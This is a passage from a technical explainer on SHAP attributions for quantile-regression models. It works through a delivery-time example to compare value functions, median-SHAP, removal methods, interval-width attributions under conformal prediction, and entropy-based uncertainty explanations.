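φ_traffic = ½ · (58.73 − 55.20) + ½ · (62.25 − 58.74) = 3.52

Distance adds three times as many minutes to the network's output as traffic does, but the two now get the same credit because nearly all deliveries over 58 minutes are long trips in heavy traffic. Knowing only one of the two features leaves two kinds of order, and only one kind can take that long. So whichever feature is known, v(S) is the time that 20% of the long trips in heavy traffic exceed.

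The contrast is clearer across all four kinds of order:

| Order | Average of quantiles: distance | Average of quantiles: traffic | Quantile given subset: distance | Quantile given subset: traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, light | −12.00 | −3.84 | −21.79 | −2.85 |
| Short, heavy | −12.00 | +3.84 | −20.47 | +3.52 |
| Long, light | +12.00 | −3.84 | +2.21 | −2.85 |
| Long, heavy | +12.00 | +3.84 | +3.53 | +3.52 |

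The average-of-quantiles columns describe what the network computes. The network's formula adds 24 minutes for the six extra kilometres of a long trip, so a long trip is 12 minutes above the average and a short one is 12 minutes below it, whatever the traffic. An engineer checking how the network uses distance should look at these columns.

The quantile-given-subset columns describe what a dispatcher learns about the outcome from knowing a feature. A dispatcher who knows nothing about an order and wants to be late only one time in ten has to allow 55.2 minutes. Long trips largely determine that allowance, so learning that a trip is long raises it only to 58.7 minutes, while learning that it is short lowers it to 34.7. This interpretation requires accurate predictions of the outcome distribution. The attributions also lack a convenient property of ordinary SHAP, which would give a long distance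 the same attribution in light and heavy traffic because the network adds the same number of minutes for it in both. Here the attribution is 2.21 in one case and 3.53 in the other.

### What the base value means

For a head that predicts the mean, the base value of ordinary SHAP equals the average outcome if the predictions are accurate and the reference cases represent the population. For a quantile head, the base value is an average of predicted quantiles for different groups of orders. Even if every prediction is exactly right, this average need not be the τ-quantile for any group of orders.

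| Quantile level | Base value (average prediction) | Share of deliveries at or below the base value | Marginal quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33.59 | 44% | 24.80 |
| 0.5 | 40.00 | 50% | 40.00 |
| 0.9 | 46.41 | 56% | 55.20 |

The two values agree at the median only because this example is symmetric. At the outer levels, the base values are much too close to the centre, because averaging predictions removes the variation between short and long trips. Only about 12% of deliveries fall between 33.59 and 46.41, so these values are not the ends of an 80% interval for an unknown order.

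A chart of SHAP values should therefore label the base value "average predicted 0.9-quantile", not "90th percentile". Choosing reference orders by their predictions, as Hentschel proposes, can bring the base value close to 55.2, but the other subset values are still averages of predicted quantiles.

### Median-SHAP

Ter-Minassian, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable AI for survival analysis*, propose a different value function for models that predict a patient's median survival time. They object that ordinary SHAP compares a patient with an artificial one whose prediction equals the average, and that a few very long survival times can pull this average upwards. Their method, median-SHAP, replaces the average prediction with the median prediction:

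v(S) = median of f(x_S, X_unknown) over the reference cases

The expression f(x_S, X_unknown) is the prediction for a patient with the known features of the explained case and the unknown features of a reference case. The Shapley weights do not change, and the attributions add up to the prediction for the explained case minus the median prediction.

The median protects against extreme predictions. In one of their examples, the input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the model returns −x, or −x − 1,000 when x is above 0.99. The average prediction is −10.5, so ordinary SHAP gives a case with x = 0.5 an attribution of +10. The median prediction is −0.5, so median-SHAP gives it zero. Another of their examples is less convincing. For f = 1000 · x_1 + x_2, with both features standard normal, they argue that ordinary SHAP is misleading at the input (0, 1) because it assigns 0 to the first feature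 and 1 to the second. Median-SHAP assigns the same values, because the medians equal the means.

The median of the predicted medians also differs from the median outcome. Suppose 60% of patients survive 20 to 40 months and 40% survive 50 to 70 months, with all times in each range equally likely. A correct model predicts 30 months for the larger group and 60 for the smaller. The average prediction is 42 months and the median prediction is 30, but the median survival time is 36.7. Median-SHAP would start from 30 months, although 70% of patients live longer than that.

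Extending the idea to other quantile levels makes the problem worse. In the delivery example, the 0.9-quantile of the four predicted 0.9-quantiles is 62.25 minutes, and 97.5% of all deliveries take no longer than that.

#### Is the reference a real patient?

Ter-Minassian and colleagues say that median-SHAP compares each patient with the "median individual", a real person in the data. With a single feature, this is correct if the number of reference patients is odd. If the number is even, the median is usually defined as the average of the two middle predictions, which may not match any patient's prediction. With several features, the claim is correct for the total attribution but not for the individual attributions.

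Suppose a model predicts survival by adding a number of months for age and a number for heart rate. The explained patient gets 8 months for each, so the prediction is 16. There are three reference patients:

| Reference patient | Age | Heart rate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 5 | 11 |

With nothing known, the median prediction is 10, which belongs to patient A. With the explained patient's age known, the three combined predictions are 17, 10 and 13. Their median, 13, uses the heart rate of patient C. With only the heart rate known, they are 9, 12 and 14, and the median uses the age of patient B. The attributions are

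φ_age = ½ · (13 − 10) + ½ · (16 − 12) = 3.5

φ_heart rate = ½ · (12 − 10) + ½ · (16 − 13) = 2.5

A direct comparison with patient A would give +7 for age and −1 for heart rate. These values also add up to 6 months, but median-SHAP gives heart rate a positive value even though the patient's heart rate is slightly less favourable than that of patient A, the supposed reference. The method as proposed draws its reference cases from patients who resemble the explained one in the known features. The reference group therefore changes with every subset of features, which can make the median move between people even more often. A doctor who wants a comparison with a real patient can use that patient as the only reference case in ordinary SHAP.

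#### Results on patient data

Ter-Minassian and colleagues tested median-SHAP on two datasets, one of 500 heart-attack patients, 215 of whom died during the study, and one of 198 breast-cancer patients, 51 of whom developed metastases. They trained a random survival forest (an ensemble of decision trees for survival times) on the four most important features in each dataset. They then labelled each patient by whether the predicted survival time was above or below the median prediction, trained a classifier on these labels and computed its SHAP values. They reasoned that if median-SHAP describes how a patient differs from the median, its attributions should resemble the classifier's.

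The table shows the mean difference from the classifier's attributions after scaling, so values near zero are better.

| Dataset and feature | Ordinary SHAP | Median-SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attack: age | 7.84 | 1.87 |
| Heart attack: body mass index | 2.1 | −0.1 |
| Heart attack: congestive heart failure | −0.54 | −1.03 |
| Heart attack: heart rate | 6.51 | 1.22 |
| Breast cancer: X202240 | 0.04 | 0.001 or less |
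| Breast cancer: X219724_s | −3.32 | −1.41 |
| Breast cancer: X214806 | −2.54 | −3.57 |
| Breast cancer: X203306_s | 10.51 | −1.28 |

Median-SHAP was closer for six of the eight features and further away for one in each dataset. The differences are averages of signed numbers, so large errors in opposite directions could cancel, and the tables give no measure of spread. The samples are small, and the training patients also served as the reference population. The test also favours the median because the classifier's labels are split at the median prediction. It supports the claim that median-SHAP reflects a patient's position relative to the median, but it doesn't test whether the method divides the attribution correctly among the features.

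### Filling in the unknown features

Distance and traffic are independent, so it has not mattered so far whether the software draws an unknown feature's value from all orders (marginal removal) or only from orders that share the known feature values (conditional removal). Jullum, Olsen and colleagues (2025) note in *shapr* that Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional removal but proposed an estimation method that uses marginal removal. Almost all the software packages surveyed in the paper still offer only marginal removal.

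To see the effect on a quantile, suppose that long trips usually take place in heavy traffic. Let 40% of orders be long trips in heavy traffic, 40% short trips in light traffic, and 10% each of the other two combinations. The network's formula does not change. For the long trip in heavy traffic, the attributions are:

| Value function | Base value | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of quantiles, marginal removal | 46.41 | 12.00 | 3.84 |
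| Average of quantiles, conditional removal | 46.41 | 9.55 | 6.29 |
| Quantile given subset | 57.42 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Marginal removal gives the same attributions as before because it depends only on the formula and each feature's own distribution. Conditional removal shifts credit to traffic, since heavy traffic now suggests a long trip. When only the traffic is known, the average predicted quantile is 0.2 × 38.25 + 0.8 × 62.25 = 57.45 minutes instead of 50.25. The base value is still 46.41. Conditional removal changes which orders enter the average, but v(S) is still an average of quantiles.

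Which kind of removal is better depends on the purpose. Jullum and colleagues object that marginal removal evaluates the model on implausible combinations of features, where its output has little practical relevance. If a network's training data contained no long trips in light traffic, its predictions for such trips could be almost anything, but they would still enter the attributions. Conditional removal, however, can give credit to a feature that the model does not use, as Sundararajan and Najmi's example showed earlier. *Explaining by Removing* therefore considers conditional removal suitable for discovering relationships in the data, and suggests that other methods may be preferable for studying the model's mechanism. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) treats the choice as a causal problem.

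The quantile-given-subset value function describes the outcome, so conditional removal is the natural choice for it. This choice has the same weakness of crediting features that the network ignores. For example, the driver's postcode will receive credit for the 0.9-quantile if it predicts traffic, even if the network doesn't use it.

### Computing the subset values

To compute the average-of-quantiles value function with marginal removal, the analyst only has to run the existing network on many combined inputs. Conditional removal requires an estimate of how the features depend on each other. The analyst can model that dependence and draw the unknown features from the model, or train a regression model to predict the network's output f(X) from the known features. With squared error as the loss, the best such regression model returns the average of f(X) given those features.

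With quantiles, it is easy to choose the wrong combination of target and loss. The next table shows what a regression on the known features estimates for each combination, and gives the result for the delivery example when no feature is known.

| Target of the regression | Loss | What it estimates | Value with nothing known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted 0.9-quantile | Squared error | Average of the predicted quantiles | 46.41 |
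| Predicted 0.9-quantile | Pinball, τ = 0.9 | 0.9-quantile of the predicted quantiles | 62.25 |
| Recorded delivery time | Pinball, τ = 0.9 | Quantile given subset | 55.20 |
| Recorded delivery time | Squared error | Mean delivery time | 40.00 |

Changing only the loss in existing SHAP code gives the second row, the counterpart of median-SHAP at τ = 0.9. To get quantile-given-subset values, the analyst has to change the target as well. Statisticians have used the pinball loss in a similar way to rank inputs over a whole population. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) defines Shapley effects for a quantile by replacing the squared error in the usual definition with the pinball loss, in a version where adding an input never lowers the value.

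#### Pooling predicted distributions

If the network predicts many quantile levels, the analyst can estimate the quantile given a subset of the features without retraining. For each reference case, the network predicts all its levels for the combined input. The analyst then pools these predictions across the reference cases and takes their 0.9-quantile. This works because quantiles at equally spaced levels are roughly a sample from the predicted distribution, and pooling the samples averages the probabilities.

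With nine levels from 0.1 to 0.9, the four kinds of delivery order give 36 values. Their 0.9 quantile, the smallest value with at least 90% of them at or below it, is 54.56 minutes, and the exact answer is 55.20. The estimate is slightly low because the nine levels leave out the slowest tenth of each group. More levels near 1 would improve it, as long as the analyst weights each value by the probability it represents.

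#### One model per subset

The alternative is to train a separate quantile model on recorded outcomes for each subset of features. With two features this takes two extra models, one for distance and one for traffic, since the value when neither feature is known is the 0.9-quantile of all recorded times. With d features it takes 2^d − 2 extra models, or 1,022 for ten features and more than a million for twenty.

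Sampling reduces the number of subsets. In experiments by Jullum and colleagues, a scheme that always includes a subset together with its complement and corrects the weights of the sampled subsets needed only 5% to 50% as many subsets as standard sampling for the same accuracy. Each remaining subset still needs its own model, and the errors of these models affect the attributions. If the distance-only model in the delivery example is 2 minutes too high, distance receives 1 minute too much and traffic 1 minute too little. The total is still correct, so a completeness check will not reveal the error.

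*Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (Olsen and Christensen, 2026) avoids training a model for each subset of features by using TabPFN, a network pretrained on more than 100 million artificial datasets. TabPFN takes a new dataset as part of its input and makes predictions for it without further training, so the analyst can run it on each subset. In a simulation with eight features, which have 254 subsets apart from the empty and the full one, the methods that did best assumed normally distributed features. This gave them an advantage because the simulated features were normally distributed. Across all the experiments, TabPFN was the most accurate method in most cases. In the rest, it was only slightly less accurate than the best method and took a fraction of the time. The paper estimates averages of predictions, so its results do not show how accurately TabPFN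 would estimate quantiles given a subset of features.

#### One network for all subsets

A single network can also learn all the subset values if its training includes inputs with missing features. Richman and Wüthrich did this for a model of claims frequency trained on data from 678,007 French motor insurance policies. They made three copies of the training data. In the first, they kept every feature and used the original model's predictions as the target. In the second, they replaced every feature with a fixed mask value and used the average prediction as the target. In the third, they masked each feature with probability ½ and again used the original predictions as the target. They started training the new network from the original model's weights.

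The mask value needs to be chosen carefully because the network receives the same input whether a feature is masked or really has that value. Richman and Wüthrich took the mask values from a real policy whose prediction was within 0.1% of the average, so that the same output is correct whether the features are masked or real. With complete inputs, the new network's loss on test data was almost identical to the original model's (23.847 against 23.849). With every feature masked, it was almost identical to the loss from predicting a constant average (25.446 against 25.445). Accuracy on partly masked inputs, which these figures don't cover, is harder to check because the true averages are unknown.

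To obtain quantiles given a subset of features, an analyst could train a network that accepts masked inputs on recorded outcomes with the pinball loss. When every feature is masked, the target would be the marginal quantile. The values that replace masked features could come from an order with a predicted 0.9-quantile near 55.2 minutes. *Explaining by Removing* also requires the choice of masked features to be independent of the data, and this condition applies here. If training masked traffic mainly on slow orders, the network would learn to predict longer times whenever traffic is missing.

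The forecasting model can also include masking from the start, which removes the need for a second network. Hertel, Pütz and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, built SHAPformer this way and tested it on the hourly electricity load of a German grid operator. SHAPformer treats related inputs, such as all the load values of one day, as one group and leaves missing groups out of the computation.

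| Method | Time per explanation (seconds) | Subsets evaluated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer with Permutation SHAP | 484 | Ten random feature orders |
| Ordinary Transformer with grouped inputs | 3.5 | Ten random group orders |
| SHAPformer | 0.6 | All subsets of groups |

Most of the saving comes from grouping the inputs, which any SHAP user can do. SHAPformer's forecast error was about 1% higher than the ordinary Transformer's, and its training took about 13 times as long. SHAPformer ranked the past load as the most important input, while the sampling methods gave it much less importance and emphasised the hour and the day of the week. On artificial data with a known answer, SHAPformer's attributions were closer to the truth, although they underestimated the effect of the month. Hertel and colleagues explained forecasts of a single value. If they trained the same architecture with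 the pinball loss, its outputs for partial inputs would estimate quantiles given those inputs, without extra computation per explanation.

### SHAP in forecasting software

Forecasting libraries have begun to offer attributions for networks with several outputs. Dai, Bader and Gysi (2026) compare ten open-source libraries in *Unified Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting*. As of June 2026, seven supported general-purpose forecasting models, but only two of those also offered explanations. One is their own library, Darts, which uses Permutation SHAP by default. The base value in Darts is an average forecast, so for a 0.9-quantile output it corresponds to the 46.41 minutes in the delivery example rather than the 55.20.

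NeuralForecast, a library from the company Nixtla, can explain the median, lower bound and upper bound that a quantile network outputs. It returns separate attributions and a separate baseline prediction for each. By default it explains only the median, so users must request the bounds explicitly. The library offers integrated gradients, gradient times input and a sampling version of Shapley values with marginal removal.

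A chart in its tutorial mislabels the starting point. The tutorial computes integrated gradients with a reference input of zeros and plots the results with a function from the SHAP package. The chart labels the baseline of 396.163 as E[f(X)], the notation for an average prediction, but the number is the network's output for the zero input. The tutorial also confirms that the baseline and attributions add up to the forecast within 0.1%, but this check cannot detect the mislabeling because the sum is the same under either label.

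All these tools explain the network's output relative to an average or a fixed reference input. To get Shapley values based on the quantile given each subset of features, an analyst has to compute those quantiles separately, by pooling or retraining, and then apply the Shapley formula. The delivery example requires four such quantiles and two lines of arithmetic.

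## Comparing quantile levels and explaining the width of an interval

NeuralForecast and similar tools return a separate set of attributions for each quantile level. A dispatcher who quotes customers a range, such as the 0.1- to the 0.9-quantile of delivery time, wants to know why that range is wide for one order and narrow for another. With ordinary SHAP or integrated gradients, subtracting the lower quantile's attributions from the upper quantile's gives each feature's contribution to the width.

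### From two heads to one interval

The width of the range is W(x) = Q_0.9(x) − Q_0.1(x). Shapley values are linear in the value function, and the average of W over the unknown features equals the average of Q_0.9 minus the average of Q_0.1. Therefore

φ_i(W) = φ_i(Q_0.9) − φ_i(Q_0.1)

The same rule holds for integrated gradients, because differentiation and integration are linear too. Both sets of attributions must use the same reference, or their difference will include the change of reference. If the software estimates SHAP values by sampling, it should use the same samples for both heads so that part of the random error cancels.

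For the long trip in heavy traffic, ordinary SHAP gives distance 12 minutes at each of the levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and gives traffic −3.84, 0 and +3.84 minutes. The order's interval is 20.5 minutes wide, 7.69 minutes wider than the average interval of 12.8. Traffic accounts for all of the excess, because distance moves both ends of the interval by the same amount. (Doubling 3.84 gives 7.68 rather than 7.69 because of rounding.)

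### Reading a profile across levels

In a location-scale model, where Q_τ(x) = μ(x) + z_τ · σ(x), linearity gives

φ_i(Q_τ) = φ_i(μ) + z_τ · φ_i(σ)

A feature's attributions then form a straight line when plotted against z_τ. The line's height at z_τ = 0 is the location effect, and its slope is the scale effect. For traffic, the height is 0 and the slope is 3, because the standard deviation is 8 minutes in heavy traffic and 5 on average. The next table adds an invented third feature, roadworks, which raises the mean by 3 minutes and the standard deviation by 2 compared with the average order.

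| Feature | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0.9 | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 12.00 | 12.00 | 12.00 | 0 |
| Traffic | −3.84 | 0 | 3.84 | 7.69 |
| Roadworks | 0.44 | 3.00 | 5.56 | 5.13 |

Roadworks seem almost irrelevant at τ = 0.1 because their location and scale effects nearly cancel there. The effect of financial conditions on economic growth, mentioned earlier, follows the opposite pattern, and is large at low quantiles and small at high ones.

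If a feature's profile bends, the feature changes the shape of the distribution and not just its centre and spread. For example, the orders in the section on gradients take about 30 minutes, or about 90 if the first delivery attempt fails. Suppose an incomplete address raises the probability of failure from 5% to 11%. With a complete address as the reference, the attribution to the address at each level is the quantile for an incomplete address minus the quantile for a complete one.

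| Quantile level | Complete address | Incomplete address | Attribution of the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30.2 | 30.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.8 | 33.0 | 33.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 34.9 | 86.0 | 51.1 |
| 0.99 | 92.5 | 94.0 | 1.5 |

An analyst who explained only the median would dismiss the address, although it dominates the 0.9-quantile. Even a profile at 0.5, 0.8 and 0.99 would miss the effect, because it is large only at levels where one order's quantile lies among the failed deliveries and the other's does not. A network that outputs only three quantiles may therefore be too coarse. *Semi-parametric bulk and tail regression using spline-based neural networks* (2025) uses a single model that gives the quantile function at every level. It scores each feature's importance over a sequence of levels using accumulated local effects, which add up the average slope of the quantile along that feature.

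### Crossing and separately trained heads

When quantiles cross, the width of the interval between them is negative. In the earlier example, the 0.8 head predicted 58 minutes and the 0.9 head predicted 55, a gap of −3 minutes. If the gap for the reference order is +2 minutes, the raw attributions for the gap add up to −3 − 2 = −5 minutes. If the software sorts its predictions, the gap becomes +3 minutes and the attributions have to add up to 3 − 2 = +1 minute. The interval is therefore narrower than the reference without sorting and wider with it. Linearity still holds for the sorted outputs, as long as the attributions for both levels include the sorting step.

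Training a separate network for each quantile causes a less visible problem, because the networks' errors can look like effects on the interval's width. Suppose one network learns a slope of 4.2 minutes per kilometre for the 0.9-quantile and another learns 3.8 for the 0.1-quantile, when the true slope is 4 for both. Each is within 5% of the true value. For a trip 3 kilometres longer than average, distance receives 12.6 minutes at the upper end and 11.4 at the lower, so it appears to widen the interval by 1.2 minutes when it actually has no effect on the width. Subtracting one attribution from the other removes the large common effect and leaves the difference between the errors. Heads that share a network body tend to make similar errors, which partly cancel.

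*On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) compares how three separately trained models rank features by average absolute SHAP value at the same quantile level. The two tree-based models had a rank correlation of 0.58 at τ = 0.01 and 0.83 at τ = 0.05, but the neural network's correlation with them was only 0.18 to 0.24. Two networks of the same design would probably agree better than a network and a tree ensemble. Still, when each level has its own model, a difference in rankings between levels is weak evidence that feature importance depends on the level, because models can disagree this much at a single level.

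The accuracy of attributions can also vary with the quantile level. In the forecasting experiments by Kamarthi and colleagues, attributions matched the planted patterns best at the lowest of the three upper quantiles. If a feature's attribution shrinks towards the tail, the feature may have less influence there, or the method may be worse at detecting it.

### Width in minutes and relative width

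Long tasks usually have wide intervals. Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke (2023), in *Quantifying and Explaining Machine Learning Uncertainty in Predictive Process Monitoring*, encountered this in 55,846 recorded production steps from a manufacturer. They predicted 90% intervals for the duration of each step with a quantile regression forest, an ensemble of decision trees that estimates quantiles from the training outcomes in its leaves. The intervals contained 89.5% of the test durations. They applied SHAP to both the prediction intervals and the point predictions. But to sort predictions into low, medium and high uncertainty, they divided the interval width by the predicted duration.

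| Production step | Mean duration (minutes) | Mean interval width (minutes) | Mean relative width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge bead | 16.5 | 32.7 | 1.73 |
| Dishing press | 90.3 | 135.2 | 1.64 |
| Plasma welding | 134.7 | 145.1 | 1.38 |

Plasma welding has the widest interval in minutes but the narrowest in relative terms, so the type of step would receive attributions of opposite sign on the two scales. Relative width is a ratio, so subtracting the attributions of the two heads does not explain it. An analyst who wants a relative measure that subtraction can explain can compute attributions for log Q_0.95 and log Q_0.05 and subtract them. The result explains log Q_0.95 − log Q_0.05, the logarithm of the ratio between the ends of the interval.

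### Conformal prediction in brief

A quantile network's 80% interval may contain only 74% of new outcomes. Conformal prediction corrects this with a set of calibration cases held out from training. It scores each case by how badly the prediction missed and takes a high quantile of the scores as a threshold. The interval for a new case contains every outcome whose score would be at or below the threshold.

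Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2025), in *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty*, use three versions:

| Version | Score of a calibration case | Interval, with threshold c |
|---|---|---|
| Standard mean regression | Absolute error of the predicted mean | Mean ± c |
| Locally adaptive | Absolute error divided by the predicted spread | Mean ± c × predicted spread |
| Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) | Distance by which the outcome lies outside the two predicted quantiles, negative if inside | Lower quantile − c to upper quantile + c |

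If the two quantiles for an order are 42 and 62 minutes and the delivery takes 65, the order's CQR score is 3. If the delivery takes 50, the score is −8, because 50 is inside the interval, 8 minutes from the nearer end. For an 80% interval, c is roughly the 0.8-quantile of these scores. If c is 1.5 minutes, the method extends every interval by 1.5 minutes at each end.

The guarantee holds for any distribution shape, provided that calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable (their order carries no information). With n calibration cases and no ties, a new outcome falls inside an interval of nominal coverage 1 − α with probability between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). This probability is an average over all cases. In the delivery example, standard mean regression with 80% coverage gives every order an interval of ±6.74 minutes, which contains nearly all deliveries in light traffic but only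 60% of those in heavy traffic.

### The correction in ordinary SHAP

After calibration, the CQR threshold c is the same for every order. With c = 1.5, every interval widens by 3 minutes, which raises SHAP's base value, the average width, from 12.8 to 15.8 minutes. The added 3 minutes cancel when the average is subtracted from an order's width, so the attributions don't change, and traffic still receives 7.69 minutes and distance none.

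This is mathematically harmless, but it can leave a large part of the interval unexplained. The threshold c reflects two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Conformal Prediction* describes aleatoric uncertainty as randomness that more data cannot reduce, and epistemic uncertainty as a lack of knowledge that more data or a better model can reduce. A poor model has larger errors and needs a larger c, which is added to the base value and not attributed to any feature.

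*A Tale of Two Uncertainties* separates the width of a conformal interval into a baseline that depends on the calibration data and Shapley attributions for the individual case's deviation from that baseline. In *ConformaDecompose*, Yapicioglu, Aksoy and colleagues (2026) also object that a single calibration threshold obscures where the uncertainty of an individual prediction comes from. They respond by localising the calibration, so their explanation refers to regions of the calibration data instead of features.

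### A game with a new model for every subset

Il Idrissi and colleagues treat the correction differently. For every subset A of the features, they train a new model on those features alone, compute new calibration scores and construct a new interval. They define three value functions from it: its width, its lower bound and its upper bound. The upper bound is useful if only one side matters, for instance when assessing the risk of a flood from a predicted river level. For CQR, the width is

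v(A) = Q_upper,A(x_A) − Q_lower,A(x_A) + 2 · c_A

where the subscript A marks quantities from the model trained on A. The correction now has a subscript too, so it no longer cancels. Suppose c is 0.2 minutes with no features, 0.5 with distance, 1.0 with traffic and 1.5 with both, because the larger models overfit more. These corrections alone add 0.8 minutes to the width attribution of distance and 1.8 to that of traffic. Part of the attribution then measures how well the training procedure worked on different subsets.

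Refitting has a larger consequence even when every model is perfect. The CQR correction is then zero, and v(A) is the width of the interval for someone who knows only the features in A. This is the quantile-given-subset value function applied to both ends. For the long trip in heavy traffic, the 80% intervals have these widths:

| Features known | Standard mean regression | CQR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.40 | 30.40 |
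| Distance | 13.48 | 13.48 |
| Traffic | 30.40 | 37.46 |
| Both | 13.48 | 20.50 |
| **Shapley value of distance** | −16.92 | −16.94 |
| **Shapley value of traffic** | 0 | +7.04 |

Distance has no effect on the spread of delivery times for given inputs, but the refitted version gives it by far the largest attribution because a dispatcher who does not know the distance must allow for both short and long trips. With standard mean regression, traffic receives nothing, since knowing it does not improve the predicted mean. Ordinary SHAP on the finished CQR interval gives 0 for distance and 7.69 for traffic. An engineer who asks which inputs make the network's intervals wide needs ordinary SHAP, while the refitted version is for someone deciding which information to collect to make intervals narrower.

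### Shapley and proportional Shapley values

Il Idrissi and colleagues also question the equal treatment of features in the Shapley value. They start from Harsanyi dividends, which measure what a group of features adds beyond the contributions of its smaller subgroups. For two features, the joint dividend is

v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) + v(∅)

The Shapley value divides each joint dividend equally among the features in its group. The proportional Shapley value divides it in proportion to |v({j})|, the magnitude of each feature's value on its own. With either method, the attributions add up to v(all features) − v(∅).

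In the delivery example, the interval for the short trip in light traffic is 30.40 minutes wide with no features known, 13.48 with distance, 27.37 with traffic and 5.13 with both. Knowing distance alone narrows it by 16.92 minutes, and knowing traffic alone narrows it by 3.03. Knowing both narrows it by 5.32 minutes more than the sum of these two reductions, and the methods divide this extra reduction differently.

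| Division of the joint 5.32 minutes | Distance | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Equal (Shapley) | −19.58 | −5.69 |
| Proportional to the width with one feature known | −18.68 | −6.59 |
| Proportional to the reduction from one feature | −21.43 | −3.84 |

The second row follows the published formula literally and has an odd result. Traffic gets two thirds of the joint reduction because knowing only the traffic leaves a *wide* interval. The third row first subtracts v(∅) from every value, as in the normalised value functions that Il Idrissi and colleagues also define, and the more informative feature gets the larger share. Subtracting a constant from every value changes proportional Shapley values but not ordinary ones, so anyone who uses the proportional ones for widths has to state whether the values were normalised.

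Il Idrissi and colleagues suggest computing both kinds. If the rankings agree, they do not depend on how the method divides joint effects. Both can still be wrong, since they use the same fitted models.

### Approximating the game

Il Idrissi and colleagues avoid training all 2^d models by drawing m random orders of the features and averaging the change that each feature causes when it joins. This requires at most m × d models, and fewer if the same subset occurs in several orders. They prove that the estimates are unbiased and approach the exact values as m grows. They get proportional values from the same models by reweighting each sampled order by how much more or less likely it would be under the proportional scheme.

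They tested the approximation on artificial data with 16 features, for which the exact game needs 65,536 models. They used linear models and the interval width from standard mean regression, and repeated the sampling 150 times for each value of m. The estimates converged to the exact Shapley values, and at m = 1,000 the computation was ten times as fast.

Real data show how quickly the cost grows:

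| Dataset | Cases | Features | Orders sampled | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete strength | 1,030 | 8 | Exact | 256 |
| Protein structure | 45,730 | 9 | Exact | 512 |
| Bike rentals | 17,379 | 12 | Exact | 4,096 |
| Facebook posts | 79,788 | 37 | 200 | 6,814 |
| School class sizes | 2,161 | 38 | 200 | 7,220 |
| US crime | 1,993 | 101 | 200 | 19,780 |
| Blog comments | 52,397 | 238 | 50 | 11,841 |

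With many features, random orders rarely share subsets. The blog data required 11,841 models out of a possible 50 × 238 = 11,900, and each attribution is an average of only 50 changes. All the models were linear regressions or tree ensembles, which train quickly. Training a deep quantile network thousands of times would seldom be practical. A single network trained with masked inputs, as described in the previous section, could supply the quantiles for all subsets, but the analyst would still have to compute c_A for each subset.

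### What the experiments found

In their main test with known answers, Il Idrissi and colleagues used five features that determine the mean of the outcome, five others that determine its variance and an eleventh that has no effect. They trained boosted trees on 10,000 cases and compared Shapley values for the predicted mean, the predicted variance and the widths of locally adaptive and CQR intervals. The features' importance for the widths lay between their importance for the mean and for the variance. The researchers conclude that interval-based measures capture something that the mean and variance do not.

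The delivery calculation suggests a simpler reason. When the method trains a model without a feature that drives the mean, that feature's effect becomes part of the unexplained variation and widens the interval. Features that affect only the mean will therefore receive width attributions even if the noise is normal and its variance fully describes the uncertainty. A further complication is that the CQR models predicted the 0.1- and 0.9-quantiles, but the intervals were meant to have 99% coverage. For normal noise of constant spread, the correction has to double the width to reach that coverage, so much of what the Shapley values divide comes from c_A.

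On the concrete data, the feature ranking for interval width differed from the SHAP ranking for the predicted mean, with both random forests and boosted trees. On the Facebook data, the ranking for the CQR upper bound depended on the division rule (equal or proportional) and the model (linear quantile regression or quantile forest). No correct ranking is known for these datasets, so the results show that these choices matter but not which choice is best.

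### Entropy instead of width

Entropy also expresses uncertainty in one number. It is the average of −log p(y) over the outcome distribution with density p, and it is low when the probability is concentrated on a small range of outcomes. For a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, it equals ½ · log(2πe · σ²), which does not depend on the mean.

*Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) uses entropy as the payoff in a Shapley game. In its motivating example, the outcome has mean X and standard deviation Z. Ordinary SHAP for the predicted mean attributes everything to X, although Z determines how far the outcome is likely to be from the prediction. The paper gives two versions of the game, which parallel the two value functions for quantiles. In the first, v(S) is the entropy of the outcome when only the features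 in S are known. In the second, v(S) is the entropy given all features, averaged over the unknown ones. The experiments use the second version because it needs only one model of the uncertainty.

Watson and colleagues trained one model for the mean and another for the logarithm of the squared errors. In their test data, five features affected the mean and five affected the variance. Il Idrissi and colleagues based their own test on a similar design. SHAP values for Watson and colleagues' second model clustered around zero for the features that affect only the mean. This fits the explanation that refitting, not the use of quantiles, gave such features a share of the interval width.

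A network that outputs a variance can be explained even more directly. In *Identifying Drivers of Predictive Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Iversen, Witzke and colleagues (2025) gave a network separate heads for the mean and the variance, and applied standard attribution methods to the variance head. In artificial data with 75 features, of which five drove the noise, SHAP identified all five when applied to the variance head but none when applied to the mean head. Iversen, Witzke and colleagues also measured, for each case, the share of the true noise features that each method ranked at the top.

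| Method | Simple noise | Complex noise |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP on the variance head | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Integrated gradients on the variance head | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Method of Watson and colleagues | 0.59 | 0.49 |

The last row compares different models as well as different explanation methods, because Iversen and colleagues implemented that method with boosted trees instead of the network. The drop for integrated gradients is more informative because integrated gradients and SHAP were both applied to the same kind of network.

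### When width and entropy should disagree

If the features change only the centre and spread σ of the outcome, entropy and the logarithm of the interval width each equal log σ plus a constant. Averaging over the unknown features therefore gives both the same Shapley values. In the delivery example, heavy traffic receives 0.69 (half of log 4) and distance receives zero on either measure. Attributions for entropy and for the width in minutes then differ only because entropy is on a log scale.

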